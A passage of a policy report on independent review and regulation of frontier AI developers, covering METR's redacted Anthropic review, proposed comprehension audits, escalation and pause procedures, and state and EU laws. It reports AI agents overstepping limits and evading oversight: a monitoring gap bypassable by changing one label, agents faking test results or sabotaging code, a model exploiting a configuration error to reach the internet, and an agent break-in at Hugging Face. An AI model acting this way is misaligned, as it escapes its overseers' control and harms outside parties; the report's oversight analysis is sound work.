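Anthropic could remove non-public information from both reports, but METR could disclose when a removal mattered. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others.

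| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | Index scores, including those of unreleased models, and results under other assumptions | Much of the other evidence for the speed-up |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | The estimate and how uncertain METR is about it | METR's main reasons for it |
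| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration in the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Readers therefore rely more on the published benchmark analysis than METR did. Someone who finds nostalgebraist's explanation convincing can examine the index scores, but not the evidence that led METR to attribute most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, which may be true, but readers can't check it.

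Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another team might interpret the same records differently, which is a good reason to let one review them.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His argument has some force, because if the report revealed which research methods had sped up most, competitors could copy them and the review would add to the danger it was meant to assess. But the same argument applies to almost any evidence about the causes of rapid progress, and the company that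 decides when to use the argument benefits from secrecy. METR wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic could let a second evaluator examine the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees. Anthropic could also release the evidence once the methods were no longer new. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report. Whoever examined it would need the expertise to interpret it, but could keep the secrets confidential.

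Even with the redactions, the public learned much more because of METR's review, including how close the private estimate was to two. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

### Comprehension audits

METR's assessment measured how fast the research was moving but did not test whether the people in charge still understood the work. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* proposed a way to test this.

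The paper argues that AI will produce too much work for people to keep track of well before its work becomes too difficult for them to judge, which researchers have long worried about. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". People who don't read the code are less likely to notice that an agent has faked a test result or misunderstood its instructions. If the mistake affects a model's training, the developer may never find it, or may have to train the model again to correct it.

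A comprehension audit has four stages:

- **Selection.** Independent auditors, ideally embedded in the company, follow the research and choose a "contribution" to examine. This is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method or the conclusion of an experiment. It may consist of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.
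- **Interview.** The responsible staff explain the contribution to the auditors without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. No one person has to know everything, but somebody on the team must understand each key part.
- **Grading.** The auditors grade the team's understanding against a minimum standard.
- **Follow-up.** If the team fails, it stops work on the contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until it has corrected the problem and the auditors have verified this. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company has to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards until the pattern ends.

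The standard depends on what people can reasonably be expected to know.

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the code behaves, and how the team did the work | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity, with signs of proper care |
| The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than is normal in the field |

Suppose two researchers have 200 agents search for a better mix of training data, and the company adopts the result. The auditors ask how the agents compared the mixes, why they discarded some runs, and what the filtering code does with duplicate documents. The researchers can answer the first two questions, but neither has read the filtering code. The company would have to stop using the new mix until one of them could explain the filter. The researchers would not have to explain why the mix makes the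 model better at mathematics, because perhaps nobody can.

This kind of audit leads directly to a decision, unlike most measures of automation. If nobody can explain how a new training method works, the company has a clear reason to stop and find out, whereas it is hard to know whether having AI write 90% of its code is too much.

### How many projects to sample

Auditors cannot interview the team behind every project, so they take a sample. Suppose a developer completes 1,000 projects in a quarter, 20 of which have a serious flaw that nobody on the team understands, and auditors examine a random 5%. Each flawed project has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

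That calculation assumes auditors always recognise the flaw. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40% (1 − 0.975^20). If they always recognise it and the same number of flawed projects appears every quarter, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one within a year (1 − 0.95^80).

Reviewing a random sample of projects is a reasonable way to find out whether teams often fail to understand their work, but a poor way to find one particular flaw. If a model has sabotaged a single project, a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it.

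Auditors can improve these odds by focusing on the most important work. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 projects affect training or monitoring, and these include 15 of the 20 flawed ones. If auditors do 40 of their 50 audits in this group and the other 10 elsewhere, their chance of finding at least one flaw rises from 64% to about 97%. They should still choose at random within each group, so that teams cannot predict who will be audited next.

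The sample also has to grow with the research. If AI doubles the number of projects and the share of flawed ones stays the same, 50 audits will still have about a 64% chance of finding at least one flawed project, but on average they will miss 39 instead of 19. A developer that keeps its audit team the same size could see the same results every quarter while the number of undetected flawed projects doubled.

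If each audit took an auditor two days, 50 audits a quarter would take 100 days, or somewhat less than two full-time auditors. The audits may take even more of the researchers' time, because they would have to understand work that they could otherwise have accepted and moved on from. Getting researchers to understand the work is the purpose of the audit, so a company could not spare them this time without making the audit useless.

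### Evidence and limits

Comprehension audits are still a proposal. The paper found no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes staff understanding a condition for continuing development. Other industries certify what people know, as nuclear power does with plant operators, but those people work with systems that engineers understand much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

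The paper offers indirect evidence that the problem is real. It analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they produced more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Accounts that ran many automated agents received far fewer still. This does not prove that understanding has declined, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting on it. Open-source projects also may not resemble the work inside a large developer.

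The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Mosier and colleagues (1996) found that people check automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for decisions. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve understanding even in teams that auditors never visit, though nobody has tested this at an AI company.

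A team can also pass the audit with a bad project. Researchers may understand exactly how an experiment works and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. They may also prepare by asking an AI to explain the code. This is harmless if the explanation is correct, but if the same model wrote the code and hid something in it, its explanation may leave that out. And the audit doesn't require staff to explain a model's inner workings, so it would reveal little about any hidden goals the model had learned.

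The paper therefore treats comprehension audits as an addition to technical safeguards such as oversight red-teaming, in which a developer directs an AI to sabotage research and sees whether the developer's normal checks catch the sabotage. Auditors could test their own method similarly, by planting flaws in a few projects and counting how many the interviews expose. The measured detection rate would replace the assumption behind the 64% figure.

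## What a finding sets in motion inside the company

During its three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that part of the company's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could bypass this monitoring by changing a single setting, which would give its activity a different label. METR also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. But Charnock and colleagues observe that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix the faults.

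### From a finding to a decision

Charnock and colleagues propose such a procedure. Reviewers first take the finding to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to review it and oversee the response. This makes it harder for the team at fault to set the finding aside. But the employee may want to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive remedy.

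The finding then needs a deadline. Suppose the senior employee has a week to respond, engineers have 30 days to make the repair, the retest takes a week, and the board has two weeks to settle any dispute. A government body would first hear of an unrepaired fault after 58 days. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the tasks that models can finish would be about 36% longer by then. The limits on what the agents may do in the meantime therefore matter a great deal, and the company loses nothing by being slow if the agents carry on as before.

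The senior employee has to decide whether the work should continue, continue with restrictions, or stop. With the labelling fault, work could continue if a second monitor covered the same activity. If not, the company could prevent agents from changing the label, or keep them away from training code until it had closed the gap. It should stop the agents altogether if it can't tell whether any have already used the gap to do something harmful.

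According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### The retest and the next level up

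After a repair, reviewers should repeat the attack that worked and try variations on it. If the attack used to succeed one time in ten, it would have to fail 29 times in a row before the chance of seeing that result with a useless repair dropped below 5%.

A good result on general safety tests is no substitute for repeating the attack. Charnock and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, even though Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

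If nobody retests, the company can close the case just by saying the problem is fixed. Reviewers who stay at the company can see when a deadline has passed, but visiting reviewers may not find out until they return.

When the repair fails or the senior employee does nothing, the finding goes to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps only if that body is independent and can compel managers to act. Charnock and colleagues leave open which findings should be escalated. A simple rule would be to escalate every serious finding that is still open after its deadline, so that reviewers don't have to persuade anyone that a manager has behaved badly.

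As a last step, reviewers would send a government body a largely unredacted report, perhaps only about possible breaches of the law or imminent threats to safety. The contract would specify who receives the report and what justifies sending it. Charnock and colleagues expect reporting to government to be hard to arrange while reviews are voluntary, so they recommend starting with a procedure that ends with the board. If the board does nothing, reviewers can still publish, and individuals can still blow the whistle.

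### OpenAI's safeguards from training to release

OpenAI described its current procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The procedure divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

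During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their isolated environments. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Before employees can use a model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models.

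OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops research models. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system fails.

The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore run for about an hour even if everyone met their targets. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports a slower response in September. The automatic pause should shorten this kind of failure, but it covers models that reach the internet, so an agent sabotaging code inside the company might not trigger it.

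OpenAI has stopped work several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models intended for release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones provided more evidence of alignment. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because one had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model could meet the company's safety standards.

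These pauses slowed OpenAI down, so its safeguards are more than a formality. But safeguards that depend on a model's capability fail if the company misjudges that capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin, said the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. A safety review between stages could fail for the same reason if it relied on the same estimate.

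In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. Even a less rigorous document would make someone write down why it is safe to continue, which gives reviewers a specific argument to challenge.

### Who can stop work, and the exceptions

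In December 2025, METR found that eight of twelve company policies included conditions for halting development, and nine included conditions for halting deployment. Six policies had both, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since replaced its commitment to pause with a more conditional one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Management; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The company, by its own assessment of the risk |
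| What must exist before work continues | Regular risk reports explaining why the benefits justify the risks; safeguards for each threshold are mostly plans | Safeguards during development for models at Critical; a safety review before each new stage | Adequate security for the weights; a safety case before high-risk internal use or release |
| Exception tied to competitors | Promises to delay only if it clearly leads, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker | May lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May count similar public models with weaker protections when judging a release |

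OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee then oversees the decision, which is a weaker check than requiring the committee's consent beforehand. If the group recommends stopping and leadership disagrees, the work can continue unless the board steps in.

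The standard of proof is also vague. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the framework did not specify how confident the company had to be that the safeguards met this standard. Two honest managers could read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rule.

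Anthropic's promise to delay has a broad exception. Suppose four companies are close to a dangerous capability and none clearly leads. Anthropic and one competitor have weak safeguards, while the other two have strong ones. That one competitor's weak safeguards are enough to release Anthropic from its promise, though it may still choose to delay.

OpenAI's exception has more conditions. Before lowering its requirements in response to a competitor's release, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Outsiders can see whether a competitor has released a dangerous model, but they would have more trouble checking whether every company near the frontier has strong safeguards on its unreleased models.

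Exceptions of this kind go back to the first proposals for safety frameworks. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes an "escape clause" in METR's early work on them. The clause would let a developer continue past its own limit if the risk from AI was already intolerable and stopping would make it worse. In return, the developer would have to notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real. Painter, then METR's policy director, acknowledged that nobody had worked out exactly what these duties required. Without that detail, a company could use the exception and do very little in return.

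Companies can also rewrite their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which in places goes beyond what the law requires, while a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties. New versions of Anthropic's policy took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Reviewers should therefore record which version applied when they made a finding, or a later revision could make a breach look like compliance.

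### What the public learns

Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. It would cover what they examined, what they found, the evidence for each finding, what remains uncertain, and which earlier recommendations the company has not carried out. The company would publish its own response, with a timetable for the changes it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. A shorter summary would be easier to clear for publication, but there might be pressure to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt.

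The company would see the report first and could point out factual errors. It could also redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but it could not redact material merely because it was unfavourable. The reviewers would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions.

Suppose a report concludes that a company's monitoring is adequate, but the company redacts the share of agent activity that the monitors missed. If the reviewers say that this redaction is important, readers will know not to treat the published evidence as the whole case. It would be more useful if the reviewers could also say whether the missing figure strengthens or weakens the conclusion.

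Actual agreements have been looser. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the assignment and its terms. METR's report on four companies left out some supporting context without marking each omission, though METR did not need the companies' approval to publish. In its later reports on Anthropic, METR could at least disclose when a redaction mattered.

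Some delay in publishing a finding is reasonable. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include "responsible disclosure periods", which can give a company time to fix a security hole before anyone describes it publicly. The delay needs a fixed end, or a company that never fixed the hole could keep the finding secret indefinitely.

Companies also have to decide which incidents to disclose. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Employees can now flag an incident for possible publication, and any disagreement goes to the Safety Advisory Group. That group also advises on safeguards, so it may have to decide whether to publicise the failure of safeguards it recommended. Giving an outside reviewer a vote in these disputes would help.

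### Whether reviewers should be able to block work

Charnock and colleagues would let reviewers publish and escalate findings, but the company would decide whether to stop work. *Comprehension Audits* instead proposes that a failed audit stop the team's work.

The main argument for giving reviewers the power to block is that reporting alone can be too slow. A quarterly report may describe a fault that is three months old, and a model can do a lot of damage while managers and reviewers argue. Reviewers who can only report also depend on someone else caring about what they publish.

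But reviewers make mistakes too, and they don't bear the losses from a needless pause. If reviewers had a veto, managers might treat its absence as approval and check less carefully themselves. A company would also have more reason to choose lenient reviewers or refuse voluntary reviews.

A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. Reviewers could stop a particular activity for up to a week, no more than twice a quarter, and the hold would end unless the board extended it. At worst, needless holds would stop that activity for two weeks out of thirteen. The board would have to decide with the work already stopped, and the reviewers would not have to run the company. Having only two holds should discourage reviewers from using one to win a minor argument.

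### A company judging its own case

At almost every step before a finding reaches government, the people who decide work for a company that loses money and time if it stops, and they know that competitors may continue. OpenAI accepts that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, but has not specified where the first threshold should be or how to pass the check.

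Companies have slowed down despite competition. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model until January 2027 and will try a 14-day waiting period for research that expands AI capabilities (Radar Digital, *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit*, 2026). It plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

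These are substantial steps, but Anthropic chose them and can end them. Pausing general release also does not by itself stop employees from using a model to speed up research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A procedure for serious findings has to work even when someone fails to do their job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

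One reply to the objection is that boards have duties beyond the next product launch. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. But directors learn most of what they know from managers, so this reply is much stronger if reviewers can take a finding directly to the board.

Painter argues that once a company publishes what it must do before going further, its leaders can see that safety work might one day delay their most important product. In his experience, they then hire more safety and security staff than they otherwise would. Publication therefore also helps before a company breaks a promise, though less so if the promise has a large exception.

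Employees and reviewers may also know that a company is ignoring a finding. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting people who report them from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues want embedded reviewers to have similar protection from both the developer and their own employer, with exceptions to their confidentiality agreements for serious concerns. They admit it is hard to define which concerns qualify. A reviewer who isn't sure the exception covers her may keep quiet, so the contract should give examples and name someone outside the company she can ask before she discloses anything.

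## Laws, government agreements and proposals

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own policies on when their work has to stop, but not the laws that California, Illinois, New York and the European Union have passed. These laws still leave many of the most important decisions to the companies. A legal duty can start on a date, after an event, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability. The American laws rely mostly on dates and events, which legislators can define without first agreeing on how to measure what a model can do.

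### Which developers the state laws cover

The three state laws cover almost the same companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares their thresholds. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

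(Other summaries give different figures for New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, list a minimum computing cost of $100 million, which probably comes from the law before New York amended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as closely following the amended version.)

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, wherever the developer is based, which in practice means every major developer in the world. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

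The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which California and Illinois define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

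A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts. But the threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then in two years developers could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using a ninth of the computing. The new model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside all three laws.

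California's legislators expected this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. It can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts.

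### Duties that start on a date

Illinois has the most demanding duty of this kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to comply. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

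The first audits under the Illinois law come almost 18 months after its signing. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the tasks that models can finish would become about 18 times as long in that period (2^(544/131)).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a company's auditors access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict their notes. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet all these requirements, because accounting firms may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety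 groups may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and disclosures. That section requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, but the company sets the capability thresholds. If a company sets its cyberattack threshold too high and its model stays below it, an auditor could truthfully report that the company has complied. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the threshold is sensible.

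The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The results of a four-month audit could therefore be published five months after it began, when some of the evidence would be nearly five months old.

A second date-based duty applies directly to internal use. California already requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois has adopted the same rule. These summaries are confidential, so a company can describe an unreleased model without revealing it to competitors.

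A developer may replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the state in writing. The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", but neither law specifies how thorough that assessment must be. A company that examined its internal models briefly and sent a short summary on time might still comply.

California and Illinois will also publish yearly reports on safety incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's two years later. Both states will combine the information and remove names, which protects the companies but will make it hard for outsiders to connect an incident to a particular model or audit.

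### Duties that follow a release or an incident

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

California and Illinois define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company's own engineers are not a third party, so the company can give them a new model without having to publish a transparency report. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and the report would be due only at the end of such a period. A developer's framework must still cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the developer decides how much use is extensive.

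Serious incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't postpone its report until an investigation is complete. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

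Many alarming events would not meet the definition, however. California and Illinois recognise four kinds of critical incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

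Only the fourth kind doesn't require anybody to have been harmed, and it excludes deception during tests designed to produce deception. A model might break into another company's computers because its developer left a test environment connected to the internet. If nobody is hurt, the damage is small and the model doesn't deceive its developer, the event may not be reportable. Reviewers would still want to know about it, because it shows what the model will do when a safeguard fails.

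The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. The exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test that was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. But a regulator would still have to show that the agents had used deception against OpenAI's controls and that the event demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about both.

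A material change to the safety framework is another triggering event. The developer then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Developers can still relax their rules, but critics can see the change and respond to the reasons for it.

Reports from employees can also trigger scrutiny. California and Illinois protect staff who report certain dangers, and large developers in Illinois must give them an anonymous channel and monthly updates on the investigation. The special protections in Illinois cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Outside reviewers who work in a developer's office aren't its employees, so they still need the contractual protection that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

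### Capability thresholds that companies write for themselves

The state laws contain a form of capability trigger. Each large developer's framework must explain which thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models and how the developer responds when a model crosses one. Illinois can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can encourage them to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises to suspend its agents if their monitor misses more than 1% of test attacks, and another promises "appropriate monitoring". If both monitors miss 2% and both companies keep their agents running, the first has clearly broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second can argue that its monitoring was appropriate. A cautious legal department would therefore prefer the vaguer promise, even though the precise one is much more useful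 to reviewers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains why California gave companies so much discretion. Developers have much of the expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people unprotected. California therefore lets companies design their safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence, and has government bodies verify it. The report accepts that California still needs more capable evaluators, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

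Requiring disclosure first is defensible because regulators can't write good thresholds without the evidence it produces. But California has no audit requirement, so for now the state has to verify the companies' accounts largely from documents the companies supply.

### The EU's capability test

The EU's AI Act comes closer to matching duties to capability. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines mainly by high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year would cross it about 17 months earlier.

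The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter combines all three kinds of trigger:

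- **Dates.** Developers reassess their frameworks at least once a year. For their most capable models on the market, they generally update the risk report every six months.
- **Events.** They update the report sooner if something undermines the case that the model is safe, such as new tools or further training. They report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and other incidents within two to fifteen, depending on the harm.
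- **Capability.** They define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet. They also run lighter tests during development, at points they choose in advance.

The requirement to define a tier above the model's current level is good because it makes developers set each threshold before their models reach it. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Developers may use the second exception often because reviewers are scarce.

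The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 200 times the highest fine for a repeated violation in Illinois.

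### Whether the EU Act covers internal testing

Most of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests inside AI companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act reaches such tests. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. On a literal reading, a developer could test an unreleased model badly, let it attack another company, and still be outside the Act. (Ordinary computer-crime and liability laws would continue to apply.)

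The opposing argument relies on the duties for systemic-risk models, which cover risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. A duty to reduce development risks would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Once a company sells a model, regulators could therefore ask how it handled risks while building it.

The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, carried out to gather data. This definition fits a deliberate trial much better than an agent accidentally escaping its sandbox and reaching another company's live systems, even though the agent is then operating in real conditions.

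The argument for covering development is less convincing for models that a company keeps for its own research than for models that eventually go on sale. The Act's recitals guide its interpretation, and one of them exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A regulator could argue that this covers a frontier model even if the company uses it only for internal experiments. A developer could reply that recitals aren't binding, and that the Act regulates general-purpose models only when a company puts them on the market. No court has settled the question, and the models it affects may be a company's most capable ones.

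### How the binding rules compare

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
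| Due on a date | Yearly framework review; internal-use summaries every three months | The same, plus a yearly independent audit and registration | Registration every two years | Yearly framework assessment; risk reports generally every six months |
| Due after an event | Report at release; incident report in 15 days | Report at release; incident report in 72 hours | Report at release; incident report in 72 hours | Report at release; incident report in 2–15 days |
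| Due at a capability level | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Same | Same | Notification in two weeks; safeguards for each of the developer's risk tiers |
| Internal use | Framework and confidential summaries | Framework, summaries and audit | Framework on the Californian model | Disputed before release |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
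| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The American fines are too small to change a large developer's decisions by themselves. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just large enough for the Illinois audit to apply, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The publicity from a lawsuit and the documents it made public would probably matter more to them.

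### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). He also told agencies to develop benchmarks for cyber capabilities, which could one day provide a shared trigger for safety reviews. The testing is timed to public release, so the order doesn't cover models that companies keep internal.

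The accord of September 2026 goes further in this respect, because it covers training as well as deployment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the faults it finds;
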